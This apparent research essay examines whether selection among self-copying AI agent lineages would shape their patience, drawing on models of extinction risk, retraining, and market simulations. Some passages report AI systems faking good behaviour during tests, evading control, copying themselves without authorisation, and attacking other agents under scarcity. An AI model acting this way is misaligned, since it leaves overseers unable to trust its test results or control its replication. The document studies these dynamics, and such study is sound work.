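A large lineage that kept good records would soon learn how often ordinary deletions happen. With 1,000 agents, it would lose about 10 on the first day at a daily hazard of 0.01 and nearly 70 at 0.07. But a thousand copies provide no more evidence than one about a rare event that would affect all of them, such as an operator cancelling every promise at once, so uncertainty should last longest for shared risks.

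### Extinction

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, model people who discount the future only because they might die. In each period, a person has a chance m of dying from a cause that affects only them, and there is a chance M that everyone dies. The birth rate is b.

A selfish person has no reason to care which kind of death occurs, and weights the next period by (1 − M)(1 − m), where M is the chance of extinction and m is the chance of individual death. Someone who cares equally about all their descendants also counts births, at rate b, and weights the next period by (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b). If the population is constant unless it goes extinct, births offset individual deaths and this weight is 1 − M. In such a population, with a 2 percent chance of individual death each year and a 0.1 percent chance of extinction, the selfish person discounts at about 2.1 percent a year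 and the person who cares about their descendants discounts at 0.1 percent.

Growiec and Prettner also consider what they call the selfish gene perspective. Because a child carries only part of a parent's genome, Growiec and Prettner replace 1 + b with (1 + b)^α, where α is less than 1. Births no longer fully offset deaths, so individual mortality still adds to the discount rate. An exact copy of an agent carries everything the original does, so α would be 1 and a lineage of constant size would discount only for the risk of extinction.

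They conclude that people who come to see extinction as more likely should become more impatient, and therefore less willing to invest in preventing it. They make an exception for when people believe a measure will lower the risk. This exception is large, because such measures are meant to lower the risk.

Their calculation is about what people with certain values should choose, not about which values spread. An event that kills every lineage kills patient and impatient agents alike, so it never changes their relative numbers. Anyone who can still compare those numbers is in a world where the event has not happened. Selection among lineages would therefore give M no weight.

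An agent that wants star catalogues should make them sooner if everything might end, even if it has no pure time preference. But a lineage gains no lasting advantage over its rivals by copying itself sooner before a general extinction, because the extra copies would disappear too.

Selection can act on a disaster that affects only one lineage. Suppose one lineage doubles every period but is exposed to the one-in-ten disaster, while another is immune but puts so much of its resources into security that it grows by only 10 percent a period. The immune lineage wins in the long run, because the exposed one has no long-run growth. But the exposed lineage has a 35 percent chance of avoiding disaster for the first ten periods, in which case it will have grown almost 400 times as much as the immune one. If compute filled up at that point, the exposed lineage might hold nearly all of it when the disaster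 came.

### Separate sites and different code

A lineage can protect itself by running at several sites. Suppose each site has its own one-in-ten chance of the disaster each period, and the lineage then spreads its agents evenly across the sites again.

| How the risk strikes | Long-run growth per period | Growth rate plus mean death rate | Selected discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 0% | 0.105 | 0.693 |
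| Two sites | 65% | 0.604 | 0.693 |
| Ten sites | 79% | 0.687 | 0.693 |
| Each agent separately | 80% | 0.693 | 0.693 |

Adding even a second site restores most of the lost growth. This narrows the gap between growth and the discount rate by raising growth, without making agents more patient. In Growiec and Prettner's terms, spreading copies across sites turns extinction risk into individual mortality, which new copies can offset.

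Separate sites are little help if the same attack works at all of them, so a lineage might also need different code. But using models from different companies may not make failures independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also warns that counting providers or model families may overstate how diverse a system is.

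Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, use a formula that shows how much diversity can help. If N agents each vary by σ² and the average correlation between them is ρ, the variance of their average behaviour is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding agents shrinks the first term but not the second. Ross and colleagues had seven language models trade in 64 scenarios and measured the part of their trading that was not a response to mispricing. The variance of that part was 0.021 for a single model, and combining any number of models could not reduce it below 0.010. Models that scored higher on general ability tests behaved more alike. These numbers are only a rough guide to how much a lineage could gain by mixing models, because trading differs from failing under attack.

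Differences between lineages can also speed up the growth of the whole population. *Evolution, Heritable Risk, and Skewness Loving* (Heller and Robson, 2020) shows that shared luck helps when parents pass it to their offspring but the rest of the population does not share it. In the paper's example, an individual has a 10 percent chance of a birth rate of 5 percent a year and otherwise has no offspring, so the average birth rate is 0.5 percent. But if offspring inherit their parent's birth rate, and each individual draws a new one about once a century, the paper's formula gives population growth of 4.1 percent a year, because the lucky families come to dominate. Exact copies would inherit a lucky configuration in the same way, which would raise the population growth rate, r, and with it the pressure to copy early.

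### Backups and reserves

If a lineage can restore its agents from backups and still has the hardware to run them, a disaster only pauses its growth. This can make waiting more attractive. A lineage that doubles every two weeks would normally choose one copy today over three in four weeks, because today's copy would become four by then. But if it expected a 19-day pause during those four weeks, about as long as the one in June 2026, today's copy would become only about 1.6 agents. It should then wait for the three copies, provided that the pause would not delay or cancel them.

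A lineage can also keep some agents at a protected site, where they are safe from the disaster but do not copy themselves. In the one-in-ten example, a lineage that reset this reserve to about a fifth of its agents every period would grow by about 45 percent a period, compared with zero if it kept no reserve.

Identical agents might never create a reserve, because they would all make the same choice. Heller and Nehama (2023), in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, find that under shared risk, a population grows fastest if its members differ in how much risk they accept. The most cautious members should accept a safe growth factor as low as the harmonic mean of the risky option's growth factor, a mean that gives great weight to the worst outcomes. A lineage could produce this variation by giving its copies different settings.

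The harmonic mean in the one-in-ten example is about 0.02. A lineage with no reserve should therefore trade as many as 50 exposed agents now for one safe agent next period, which implies a strongly negative discount rate. Once the reserve holds about a fifth of the lineage, one safe agent next period is worth one exposed agent now, so the discount rate for safe agents is zero. But the lineage should still trade one agent now only for at least two next period if the disaster could reach those later agents.

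## Do AI systems vary and inherit patience enough for selection to act?

Selection can act on patience only if agents differ in it, their copies or successors inherit those differences, and the differences affect how fast the agents multiply. If every agent would wait equally long for an extra copy, no habit of waiting could become more common than another. The theorems about discounting describe the effect on growth but assume that patience varies and is inherited. Both assumptions are doubtful for software, and applying biological results about them to agents is an extrapolation.

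### Copying and retraining

An exact copy inherits its parent's patience, but a population of exact copies has no differences for selection to act on. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) states that modern AI systems do not naturally have heritable variation, since many are single, monolithic entities that cannot generate it. Copying software also introduces few errors. Variation therefore has to come from a developer who trains a new model, a customer who rewrites an agent's instructions, or an agent that edits its own code or notes.

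Training can produce models that differ greatly in patience, but a new model may not inherit the patience of the old one. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, treat each cycle of training and deployment as one AI generation, and note that design, not biology, determines how faithfully behaviour passes from one generation to the next. For example, a developer might preserve a model's habits by training the next model on the old one's outputs.

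Imperfect inheritance weakens selection for traits that benefit distant descendants. *The evolution of intergenerational discounting in offspring quality* (2005), a study from the ecologist Simon Levin's group at Princeton, modelled how much parents invest in each offspring. Higher mutation rates and sexual reproduction both favoured lower investment. Because traits change between generations, the descendants who eventually benefit may no longer resemble the ancestor that made the investment.

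In a hypothetical population of constant size, some agents invest in their successors and others do not. Investors make 1 percent fewer copies now so that their successors ten generations later can make more. If successors always keep the habit, selection favours investing when it raises the number of copies those later successors make by more than 1 percent.

If each retraining has a 5 percent chance of turning an investor's successor into a non-investor, or the reverse, then after ten generations 67 percent of an investor's successors invest, but so do 33 percent of a non-investor's. The benefit therefore favours investors only about a third as strongly as it would without these changes, and selection favours investing only if it adds at least about 2.9 percent. This has the same effect as a discount rate of 10.5 percent per generation. The effect resembles Rogers's factor of one-half for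 a daughter but is much weaker.

### How long selection takes

If one type of agent grows faster than the rest by s per month, the time it needs to go from a share p of the population to half is

t = ln((1 − p)/p)/s

| Starting share | Advantage of 1 percent a month | Advantage of 10 percent a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,382 months (115 years) | 138 months (11.5 years) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 691 months (58 years) | 69 months (5.8 years) |
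| 1 in 100 | 460 months (38 years) | 46 months (3.8 years) |
| 1 in 10 | 220 months (18 years) | 22 months (1.8 years) |

The size of the advantage affects the time much more than the starting share does. Raising the starting share ten-thousandfold, from one in a million to one in 100, only cuts the time to a third, while a tenfold increase in the advantage cuts it to a tenth.

Small errors in patience often produce tiny differences in growth. In the example of the creature with two chances to reproduce, a gene for discounting by mortality alone reduced growth from 20 to 19.7 percent a period. If each period were a month, the better gene would need about 400 years to spread from one in a million to half of the population.

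Lo and Zhao prove a similar formula for growth that fluctuates at random, where it gives a lower bound on the expected time for the change. They study how much AI systems help humans, not how patient the systems are, but their simulations give a rough idea of the timescale. After human control ended, the median time for a population to come close to the behaviour that selection favoured was between 600 and 2,200 AI generations, or 300 to 1,100 years at two generations a year.

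Few models are likely to last long enough for this. Lo and Zhao put a cycle of training and deployment at three months to a year. Even with a 10 percent monthly advantage, a habit that started in one in a million agents would have to survive 11 to 46 retrainings before half the population had it. If developers retrained agents every three months, and each retraining erased the habit in 5 percent of successors, the habit would lose about 1.7 percent a month, which is more than an advantage of 1 percent a month could offset.

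Human institutions have had a similar problem. Assadi argues in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that technology has recently changed so fast that each new level arrives before the practices best suited to the previous one can take over. If technological change slowed, selection would have more time to act.

Patience could spread faster through learning. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes Darwinian evolution, which selects among existing variants, from Lamarckian evolution, in which later models inherit what earlier ones learned. It also considers agents that direct their own search for improvements. An agent that learned that waiting produced more copies could pass the lesson to its whole lineage in one update, without impatient agents having to die out. But agents that learn this way would adopt whatever discount rate served their goals, and this would be the rate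 that maximises growth only if growth was their goal.

### What competes with what?

Which level of patience wins can depend on whether copies, lineages, model families or firms are competing. Lo and Zhao count a fixed amount of compute as one individual, so a large model counts as several. They define a lineage as a group that shares an inherited way of behaving, such as a model family or everything trained with one recipe.

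Copies of one released model can evolve separately only in limited ways. Anthropic, for example, says that Claude Sonnet 4.6 will keep the same underlying model for its lifetime. Its copies can still have different instructions, tools and memories, so competition among them could spread a prompt that makes agents more patient. Competition could change the model itself only by influencing what the developer trains next.

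Competition inside a firm can also favour haste while competition between firms favours patience. Suppose hasty agents take compute from patient ones in the same firm, so the hasty agents' numbers grow 5 percent a month faster. But a firm with only patient agents attracts customers 2 percent a month faster than one with only hasty agents. If two firms each run an equal mixture, neither has an advantage, and haste spreads inside both. If one firm runs only exact copies of a patient agent and the other only exact copies of a hasty one, neither habit can spread inside a firm, and the firm with patient agents gains customers faster.

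A firm can be more or less patient than the agents it sells. A patient firm might, for example, sell an agent that trades shares by the second. Competition for wealth could therefore favour patient firms without making their agents more patient.

### Groups of copies that act together

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that competition among brain emulations (ems) would favour groups whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Such a group could save an em at its most productive moment, start a copy of that saved version for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. An em that cared mainly about its own survival would try to escape. Shulman expects the gain in productivity to be large enough for these groups to outbid other ems for hardware.

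Frequent deletion would also keep a group's patience from drifting. Copies can change their values as they gain different experiences, but members of the group could agree to be replaced by a fresh copy before this happened. The group could still create variation when it wanted to. Shulman describes teaching thousands or millions of copies in different ways, using the best performers as the template for the next generation and deleting the rest. A group could breed for patience this way, then make every member a copy of the result.

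A group with shared values could also limit its own copying. Suppose n copies of an improved em can each earn 10 − n/100 a day, and each spends 1 a day on hardware. If the copies multiply until their earnings only cover their costs, there will be 900 copies and no profit. If they stop at 450, each earns 5.50, and the group profits by 2,025 a day. It could spend this on further improvements and end up with more copies later. But any member could gain by making an extra copy, so the plan depends on members who put the group first. Shulman points out that such a group would not need copyright law to limit its own numbers.

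He also warns that intense competition could push groups to adopt changes that raise productivity but might alter their values. A saved version protects a group's patience only as long as the group can keep using it and still compete.

Competition might also stop shaping the future. Assadi lists three ways this could happen: a world government could ban advantageous but unwanted practices, many actors could coordinate strongly, or a community could have defences strong enough to ignore its rivals. Shulman's groups might make coordination easier. He suggests that rival groups could enforce a treaty with joint inspection teams, regularly resetting the inspectors to saved versions so that they could not keep the secrets they learned.

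In any of these circumstances, people or agents could choose a discount rate and keep it even if it slowed their growth. Assadi notes that advanced AI could help preserve such a choice, because its developers could duplicate it, correct errors in it, and reset it if its goals drifted. But competition might already have changed the values of whoever makes the choice, so a population that had spent decades racing for compute could end the race and still choose to be impatient.

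### Developers and customers as breeders

For now, people decide which AI systems multiply. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's *Evolvable AI* distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) likewise expects humans to decide, at least at first, which systems get compute and therefore which lineages grow.

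In ordinary commercial use, customers pay for an agent's compute and the developer keeps the revenue. The developer may run more copies of an agent that works well, but the agent cannot save earnings and choose when to copy itself. The number of copies therefore depends on the developer's plans and customer demand, and the agent's patience matters only if it affects one of these.

With breeding, the discount rate also no longer depends on population growth. If the number of agents grew as fast as AI compute did in 2025, a lineage that controlled its own copying should discount copies at 1.10 a year. An agent that applied this rate to a customer's savings would spend the money rather than invest it at a safe 20 percent a year. The customer would soon switch to another agent, so developers who want to keep customers would do better to breed agents that discount money at the customer's own rate.

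Developers may also select for agents that plan further ahead, because such agents are more useful. Tannira and Bettencourt cite recent work in which enlarging an agent's context window, the amount of material it can consider at once, greatly improved its performance on complex tasks. They interpret the larger window as reduced discounting.

Selective breeding can produce traits the breeder did not want. In one of Lo and Zhao's models, humans reduce the replication of AI systems that appear to serve themselves, but their tests misjudge 10 percent of cases. Behaving well reduces the number of copies a system makes by 10 percent, faking good behaviour reduces it by 15 percent, and evading control reduces it by 20 percent. Good behaviour wins only if the penalty for failing the test is between about 12 and 56 percent. A heavier penalty favours fakers, because they always pass the test while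 some well-behaved systems fail it by mistake. A developer that screened agents for patience could similarly end up with agents that wait only during tests.

People also influence selection when they choose which systems to restore after a shared failure. Lo and Zhao consider AI systems that can use some of their resources to help humans, for example by maintaining the infrastructure that people would need to restore them. Suppose each cycle has a 5 percent chance of a failure that no system can survive without human help, and helping reduces a system's copies by 10 percent. If humans restore only the helpers, the fastest-growing lineage is one in which half the members help. If humans restore helpers and non-helpers equally often, selection favours no help at all. A breeder could therefore favour work whose benefits come only after a disaster, but it would have to keep track of which systems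 did the work.

If agents later gained control of their own copying, any patience that developers had bred into them would last only if it also helped them multiply. Lo and Zhao calculate that if a type makes 5 percent fewer copies than its rivals in each cycle, its size relative to theirs falls to about 8 percent of what it was after 50 cycles.

### How patient are language models?

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave language models a standard 27-question test, with the same kinds of choices that psychologists give people, and fitted a hyperbola to the answers. The steepness of the curve, k, was about 0.013 for the people they used for comparison and less than 0.005 for the models. With k measured per day, a reward loses half its value after about 77 days for the people and more than 200 days for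 the models.

The models discounted the future three to eight times less steeply than the people did, starting at a rate of roughly 0.16 to 0.43 percent a day. AI compute grew by about 0.3 percent a day in 2025, so the models discount the near future at about the rate that the theory predicts for agents that fill all available compute. This match is almost certainly a coincidence, because nobody selected these models by how fast they copied themselves, and their answers about money probably reflect what they learned from human writing and later training.

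The answers also change too easily to be good evidence of a lasting preference. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that writing out its reasoning made a smaller model more impatient and a larger one more patient. In another test, they offered one small model $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years, with a deadline that only the earlier payment could meet. It chose the later payment about half the time, largely because of the order of the options. Of 29 other models given the same questions, only leading commercial ones chose the earlier payment at least 95 percent of the time.

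In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models did not respond to delays and rewards in the regular way that discounting implies. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-Reasoner chose later rewards when prompts encouraged them to think about the future. An agent can easily pass on patience that comes from a prompt by giving the prompt to its copies, but that patience disappears as soon as a customer writes a new prompt.

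Developers have many ways to create variation in patience. For example, Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a pattern of numbers to one model's internal activity, which multiplied its odds of preferring a long-term option by about 3.4. A developer could use this method to produce agents with a range of patience. Selection would still require these differences to affect how many copies each agent gets.

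METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports a "time horizon" for new models, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes in half of its attempts. This is not a measure of patience. A model might complete a task that takes a person 20 hours and still prefer $10 today to $100 next year. It might also finish the task in a few minutes, without having to wait for anything.

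### Populations of models in simulations

Simulations can supply the variation and inheritance that ordinary use lacks. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues put 20 agents in a market for arithmetic answers. All ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. When an agent went bankrupt, it was replaced by a new one with an altered copy of a successful agent's prompt. The agents could not plan for the market's rules because they did not know them and got no feedback.

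In a market that fined agents for wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent over 25 rounds. In a market that charged agents for every token (roughly, a piece of a word) they wrote, accuracy fell from 37 to 10 percent. Prompts that told agents to answer at once, without showing any working, had displaced the others. In a third set of runs, where chance alone decided which agents were replaced, accuracy rose, but not by a statistically significant amount.

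Selection was very fast in the market that charged for tokens. On average, the descendants of a single founder made up 93 percent of the final population. Growing from one agent in 20 to that share in 25 rounds takes a growth advantage of about 22 percent a round. Part of this was luck, since the most successful founder's descendants reached 32 percent when only chance was at work.

The agents never chose between an earlier and a later reward, so the experiment did not measure time preference. But working through a problem is a small investment in a better answer, and selection eliminated that investment in a market that charged for it and did not reward the result. An operator that charged agents for every day of a long project and ignored the outcome might select for impatience in the same way.

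The timing of credit may matter too. In *Economy of Minds* (2026), agents that earned more survived longer and were more likely to become parents of new variants. In one run, agents that carried out tasks were more often involved in the steps that led to rewards, so they left longer lines of descendants than agents that planned the tasks. Planners might do better in a market that passed more of the reward back to them.

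*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) reports something closer to a choice about when to reproduce. Agents gathered energy on a grid and could spend 150 units of it to create an offspring. Most reproduced soon after they had enough energy, but a substantial minority built up much larger reserves first. All the agents ran on the same model, started with the same prompt and could remember only three steps, so these differences probably came from chance and circumstances, and offspring would have had little means of inheriting them.

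Differences between models were larger. When Masumori and Ikegami put two agents with little energy in a world without food, GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83 percent of trials, while Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 percent. Competition between model families would therefore act on large differences, at least in how they behave under scarcity. But describing the situation as a game cut GPT-4o's attacks to 17 percent, so even these differences depend heavily on the prompt.

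Selection for copying speed can also destroy a population. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), a population of 100 died out after 18 generations when selection rewarded only speed, because the fastest copiers had offspring that could not replicate.

### How close are agents to controlling their own copying?

Researchers disagree about how soon ecosystem scenarios could arise. The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that Müller and colleagues overstate how close AI is to dangerous Darwinian evolution. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) cites tests in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt and, in some cases, without authorisation. Müller and colleagues agree that evolution did not produce this ability, but argue that the ability makes an ecosystem scenario possible.

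An agent's patience can evolve only if its copies find compute, keep its habits, and survive long enough for differences in growth to add up. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to assess whole agentic systems for their capacity to evolve, instead of testing only what a model can do. To assess patience, regulators could record how long each agent is willing to wait, whether its copies wait equally long, and how many copies each one makes.

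For now, Boudry has the stronger case about patience. Developers control copying, models are replaced within a few years at most, and prompts change a model's choices about time more reliably than descent does. But the simulated markets show that little would have to change for selection to act. Once agents pass on their prompts and successful ones get more copies, selection can transform a population in a few dozen rounds, even if the underlying model never changes.
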